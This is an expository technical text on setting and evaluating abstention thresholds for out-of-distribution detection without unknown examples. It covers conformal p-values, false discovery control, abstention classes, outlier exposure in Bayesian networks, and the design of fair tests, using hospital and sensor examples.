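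## How can the abstention threshold be set and tested without examples of the unknown?

Every detector needs a cut-off, the score above which it abstains. Choosing one is easy with examples of both known and unknown inputs. McDougall and colleagues, for instance, compared average confidence on known and unknown classes. A hospital that wants to notice a disease it has never recorded can't do this, because it has no scores for patients with that disease. Chow's rule derives a cut-off from how harmful an error would be, but it needs accurate label probabilities, which are least reliable on unknown inputs.

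The hospital can set the cut-off using only known patients, treat one of its known diseases as unknown, or train on other data that stand in for the unknown.

### Using only known inputs

The simplest method is to measure the classifier's uncertainty on some known inputs it was not trained on, then flag any new input with higher uncertainty than 95% of them. A threshold based on training inputs would flag too many known inputs later, because a network is usually more confident on the inputs it was trained on.

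Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version of this method that comes with a guarantee. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores of $n$ held-out known inputs, the *calibration set*, with higher scores for more unusual inputs. The *conformal p-value* of a new input with score $s$ is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where # means "the number of". If $n = 99$ and three calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 4/100, or 0.04. A detector that flags every input with $p \le 0.05$ would flag this one.

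If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the five highest, which is the false-alarm rate. This argument works for any score, including mutual information on medical records and Mahalanobis distance on text.

The guarantee doesn't cover detection, however. If the score were a random number, the detector would still have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% but would catch only 5% of unknown inputs. It would catch even fewer with a score that tends to be lower for unknown inputs, as ensemble uncertainty was for planned hospital admissions.

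The guarantee also requires new known inputs to be *exchangeable* with the calibration set, meaning that their order carries no information. A drifting sensor or a new group of patients breaks this condition. *CCD* partly addresses the problem of new groups by removing whole groups from the context and calibrating on their scores.

The 5% is an average over all possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration inputs, nine sets in ten give a false-alarm rate between about 2% and 9%. With 999 inputs, the range narrows to about 4–6%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that an unlucky calibration set affects every later decision. If its scores are unusually low, all new inputs tend to look more unusual than they are. Bates and colleagues propose adjusted p-values that keep the false-alarm rate below the target for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such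 as 90%. The adjustment makes p-values larger, so the detector misses more outliers.

### When unknown inputs are rare

When unknown inputs are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are unknown. It catches 95% of the unknown inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the known ones. That gives 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 16% of the flags are right. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 68% would be right if 10% of the inputs were unknown, and 95% if half were. Many benchmarks use equal numbers of known and unknown inputs, which makes a detector look much more practical than it would be in a hospital where few inputs are unknown.

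When someone has to review every flag, it can make more sense to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this rate to a chosen maximum $\alpha$ for a group of $m$ inputs. It sorts their p-values, finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest is at most $\alpha r/m$, and flags the inputs with the $r$ smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure works on average with conformal p-values, even though sharing a calibration set makes these p-values dependent.

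The procedure needs a fairly large calibration set. With 10,000 inputs and $\alpha = 0.2$, flagging 100 of them requires p-values of at most 0.2 × 100/10,000 = 0.002. A conformal p-value can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, so the calibration set must contain at least 499 inputs.

Bates and colleagues tested a refined version of the procedure on seven numeric tables in which 10% of the test rows were outliers. They scored the rows with an *isolation forest*, which splits the data at random and treats a row as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. The target false discovery rate was 20%.

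| Data set | False flags | Outliers found | Outliers found, adjusted p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cover | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Mammography | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| Digits | 20% | 42% | 10% |
| Credit card | 19% | 68% | 61% |
| KDDCup99 | 19% | 75% | 68% |
| Shuttle | 20% | 98% | 98% |

The average share of false flags was well below the target on ALOI and Cover and close to it on the other tables, but the share of outliers found ranged from none to almost all. A user without labelled outliers would have trouble telling whether a detector finds them, because one that flags nothing could be missing every outlier or could have received only familiar rows.

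Testing whole batches of rows was easier. On Digits, the method found 97% of the batches that contained outliers, even with a stricter target of 10%. But Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that when there are three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time does so about 20% of the time.

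### Treating a known class as unknown

Known data can roughly indicate the detection rate. A company with recordings of ten machine faults can train on nine of them, treat the tenth as unknown, and repeat this for each fault. The ten results may differ widely, as WiSARD's did for different missing activities. The lowest result is a more cautious guide than the average, though a real unknown could be even harder to detect.

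The company will probably want to train its final classifier on all ten faults, which may change the scale of the scores. It should therefore keep the rule, such as "flag anything above the 97th percentile of known scores", and recalculate the cut-off on new calibration data.

Some methods use held-out classes in training as well. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues, 2021) describes an ensemble in which each network is trained to treat a random part of the training data as unknown. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, a threshold that caught 95% of the unknown images also wrongly flagged 17% of the known ones when the unknowns were scenes, and 98% when they were random noise. The held-out training images were photographs, so they may have prepared the ensemble for other photographs but not for noise.

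The AUROC for noise was nevertheless 0.93. Both figures could be right if, for example, about 6% of the noise images scored as more familiar than nearly all the photographs, while the rest scored as less familiar. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that a usable cut-off will reach the required detection rate.

Repeated tuning also makes held-out classes less informative. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best setting will appear to have an AUROC of about 0.86. Retesting it on new inputs from the same class would correct that error, but checking whether it works only for that class requires classes that weren't used in tuning. The DNA benchmark by Ren and colleagues includes such classes.

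### Training with an abstention class

Thulasidasan and colleagues add an extra label, $K+1$, to an ordinary classifier with $K$ known classes. They assign this label to every outlier from a separate collection and train the network on all the labels in the usual way. The network abstains when the probability of the extra label exceeds a cut-off.

For images, the outliers were 100,000 unlabelled pictures from a large general collection. The table gives AUROC scores with CIFAR-100 as the known data. SWAG is an approximate Bayesian method that estimates the posterior from the model's weights at different points in training.

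| Unknown images | Highest probability | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | SWAG | Abstention class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Tiny ImageNet) | 0.866 | 0.821 | 0.866 | 0.809 | 0.976 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.879 | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.839 | 0.987 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.827 | 0.834 | 0.934 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.824 | 0.805 | 0.877 |

The abstention class clearly did best, but it was the only method here trained with outliers. Its gain over the deep ensemble was smallest on house numbers, perhaps because the outlier collection contained few similar pictures. That explanation would fit Li and colleagues' finding that an "unknown" class works mainly for unknowns like those used to train it.

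The outliers must not include many known inputs. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images for each class, such as bicycles. If 500 of the 100,000 outliers also showed bicycles, the training data would contain as many bicycles labelled "unknown" as bicycles labelled correctly, and the network might abstain on half of all bicycle images.

For text, Thulasidasan and colleagues used passages from Wikipedia as outliers. They compared the abstention class with *outlier exposure*, which trains the network to give all known labels equal probability on outliers and adds no extra label. The figures are the shares of known texts wrongly flagged when the cut-off catches 95% of the unknown ones.

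| Known texts | Unknown texts | Outlier exposure | Abstention class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 18.6% | 1.8% |
| Questions (TREC) | Image captions | 0.3% | 8.3% |
| Film reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDB) | 32.6% | 0.7% |
| Film reviews (SST) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 11.3% | 0.1% |
| Film reviews (SST) | Image captions | 33.0% | 70.9% |
| Film reviews (SST) | Sentences for translation | 17.1% | 31.6% |

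The abstention class achieved near-perfect results on IMDB and Yelp, but those reviews express the same positive and negative opinions as the SST reviews. Arora and colleagues' SST classifier labelled Yelp reviews well, so rejecting them mostly discards good answers. The abstention class did much worse on image captions, which have no positive or negative label.

### Adding outliers to Bayesian training

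A Bayesian neural network can also learn from outliers. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, suspected that Bayesian networks did worse than the best non-Bayesian detectors only because they had not trained on outliers. The researchers tried four ways to include outliers in training.

- An extra "none" class labels every outlier, as in the abstention method.
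- "Soft labels" replace each label with a list of probabilities. An outlier gets the same probability for every class.
- "Mixed labels" use soft labels only for the outliers.
- An outlier-exposure likelihood includes each outlier once under every known label, so the best fit is to give all labels equal probability.

With two labels, the average penalty in the last method is $-\tfrac12(\ln p_1 + \ln p_2)$. It is 0.69 for a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) and 2.31 for (0.99, 0.01). The posterior therefore favours weights that give uncertain predictions on the outliers. Ordinary Bayesian training doesn't require this uncertainty.

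The "none" class also adds a term for unlisted classes, which a standard Bayesian classifier lacks. But the network learns to recognize this class only from the chosen outliers.

The table gives the average FPR95 as a percentage. Kristiadi and colleagues don't specify which group counts as positive. For images, the outliers were small ImageNet pictures.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SST | TREC |
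|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.7 | 52.4 | 81.0 | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 10.6 | 32.3 | 73.3 | 100.0 | 24.2 |
| Ordinary network, outlier exposure | 5.4 | 22.8 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Laplace | 19.4 | 53.6 | 81.3 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Laplace, outlier exposure | 5.4 | 23.3 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Laplace, "none" class | 6.6 | 20.1 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The outliers made a large difference to detection, but the Laplace approximation hardly changed it. With outlier exposure, the ordinary and Laplace networks are within half a point of each other in every column. The Laplace network with a "none" class did better on the CIFAR sets, but there was no ordinary network with a "none" class to compare it with, so it's unclear whether the Bayesian part contributed. The Laplace approximation did improve calibration. On CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, it reduced the average gap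 between confidence and accuracy from 13.2 to 8.8 percentage points.

The averages also don't show that the method failed on unknowns similar to the known data. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, adding a "none" class to the Laplace network reduced the FPR95 only from 61.4% to 59.6%. With the two sets swapped, the FPR95 rose from 79.5% to 80.9%. An ordinary deep ensemble did better in both cases, at 52.5% and 76.4%, without using any outliers. Almost half of the average improvement on CIFAR-10 came from one of the six test sets, which contained random noise.

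The perfect text scores are hard to trust as a forecast because results evidently depend heavily on details of the set-up. Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested outlier exposure on SST, with the same three sources of unknown text and the same general type of network, and report rates of 17–33% instead of zero.

### Rejecting more inputs

Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, combine training on outliers with a second network that decides which inputs to accept. They first train a variational Bayesian network by minimising

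$$F(q) + \lambda E(q) + \gamma C(q)$$

where $q$ is the distribution over weights. $F$ is the usual variational loss, $E$ penalises gaps between confidence and accuracy on known images, and $C$ penalises confident predictions on outliers. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two penalties.

The second network, the *selector*, accepts an input if it predicts that the confidence is accurate. It can accept a prediction with 30% confidence if such predictions are right about 30% of the time. It uses the confidence and four measures of how unusual the input's features are.

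With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the complete method improved accuracy, calibration and detection compared with an ordinary network, but it rejected about half of the known images. The detection test was also easy because its unknowns were the same kind of image as the training outliers. Huang and colleagues drew both from TinyImageNet, using 6,000 images for training and another 4,000 for testing.

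Their detection measure is the highest share of correct decisions that any rule based on confidence could reach with equal numbers of known and unknown images. Finding the best rule requires the confidence scores of the unknown images, which a real user doesn't have, so this measure doesn't solve the threshold problem either.

### Outliers for tables and sensors

Researchers who work with images or text can take outliers from large general datasets, but Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear where to find outliers for specialised problems such as medical analysis.

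One option is to create artificial unknown examples. Kristiadi and colleagues rearranged the pixels of training images, blurred the result and changed its contrast. Training on these images with a "none" class reduced the Laplace network's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 53.6% to 26.4%, not far from the 20.1% reached with real photographs. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell only to 64.5%, compared with 47.4% with real photographs. These results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because one of the six test sets contained noise made in the same way.

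A hospital could do something similar by shuffling each column of its records separately. The network could learn to reject the impossible patients this creates, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kg. But if two columns are unrelated, shuffling them produces ordinary combinations, and the network would learn to reject some normal patients. Shuffling also wouldn't imitate a new disease whose measurements fit together in an unfamiliar but coherent way. The simulated outliers used to train FoMo-0D and OutFormer have the same limitation.

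If a watchmaker borrows real recordings from another brand to use as outliers, the network may learn to recognise that brand's sensor noise instead of unfamiliar movements. Records from another hospital could teach a network to reject that hospital's patients, including those with familiar diseases. Collecting both known and outlier examples from each source would be safer, because the network couldn't then use the source to tell them apart. Old cases that specialists recorded as "other" could also be useful, if there are enough of them.

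### A fair test

A fair test needs two groups of unknown classes, one for choosing the method and its settings and another that nobody examines until those choices are final. It also needs separate sets of known inputs for training, calibration and the final test. In tables and sensor data, all records from one person or machine should stay in the same set.

The final test should report results for new classes separately from results for known classes that look different from the training data. One detector might flag 90% of patients with new diseases but only 5% of patients with known diseases from a new hospital, while another flags 90% of both groups. If the test uses only patients with new diseases from the new hospital, both detectors would get the same score. For patients with known diseases from the new hospital, the test should also report how many the classifier would have labelled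 correctly.

The number of unknown classes in a test matters as well as the number of inputs. If a detector catches all 20 examples of one new class, its true detection rate for that class could still be as low as about 86%, the lower limit at 95% confidence, and the result is even weaker evidence of how well it detects other new classes.

Simple baselines should include the highest label probability and nearest-neighbour distance. If a Bayesian method trains on outliers, an ordinary network should train on the same outliers in the same way. All methods should set their cut-offs without using the unknown inputs from the final test.

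The score with the lowest error rate on accepted inputs can differ from the one that detects the most unknown inputs. Take the 10,000 inputs above, and suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of the known ones. Without abstention, it makes 495 errors on known inputs and 100 on unknown ones, an error rate of 6.0%. The detector removes 95 unknown inputs and 495 known ones. If its false alarms are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, the error rate on the remaining 9,410 inputs is 5.0%. Another score might also flag 590 inputs but catch only 40 unknowns, along with 250 known inputs that the classifier got wrong. Its error rate would be 3.2%, so it would be better for reducing errors overall but poor for finding new diseases.

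The test should also include the cost of referral to a person. Suppose each review costs €10. The detector above raises 590 flags and misses 5 unknowns. With a stricter cut-off, it might raise 169 flags, 70 of them correct, and miss 30 unknowns. The stricter cut-off saves €4,210 in reviews but misses 25 more unknowns, so it is cheaper only if a missed unknown costs less than about €168. The hospital would need to repeat this calculation for several detection rates and shares of unknown patients, because it can't determine either from known data.

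Referral also helps only if the reviewer recognises the problem. If specialists identify 80% of the 95 unknown patients referred to them, the whole system finds 76 out of 100. Reviewers who see five false alarms for every real one may become less attentive, so a realistic test would give them flagged cases in the same proportions as at work.
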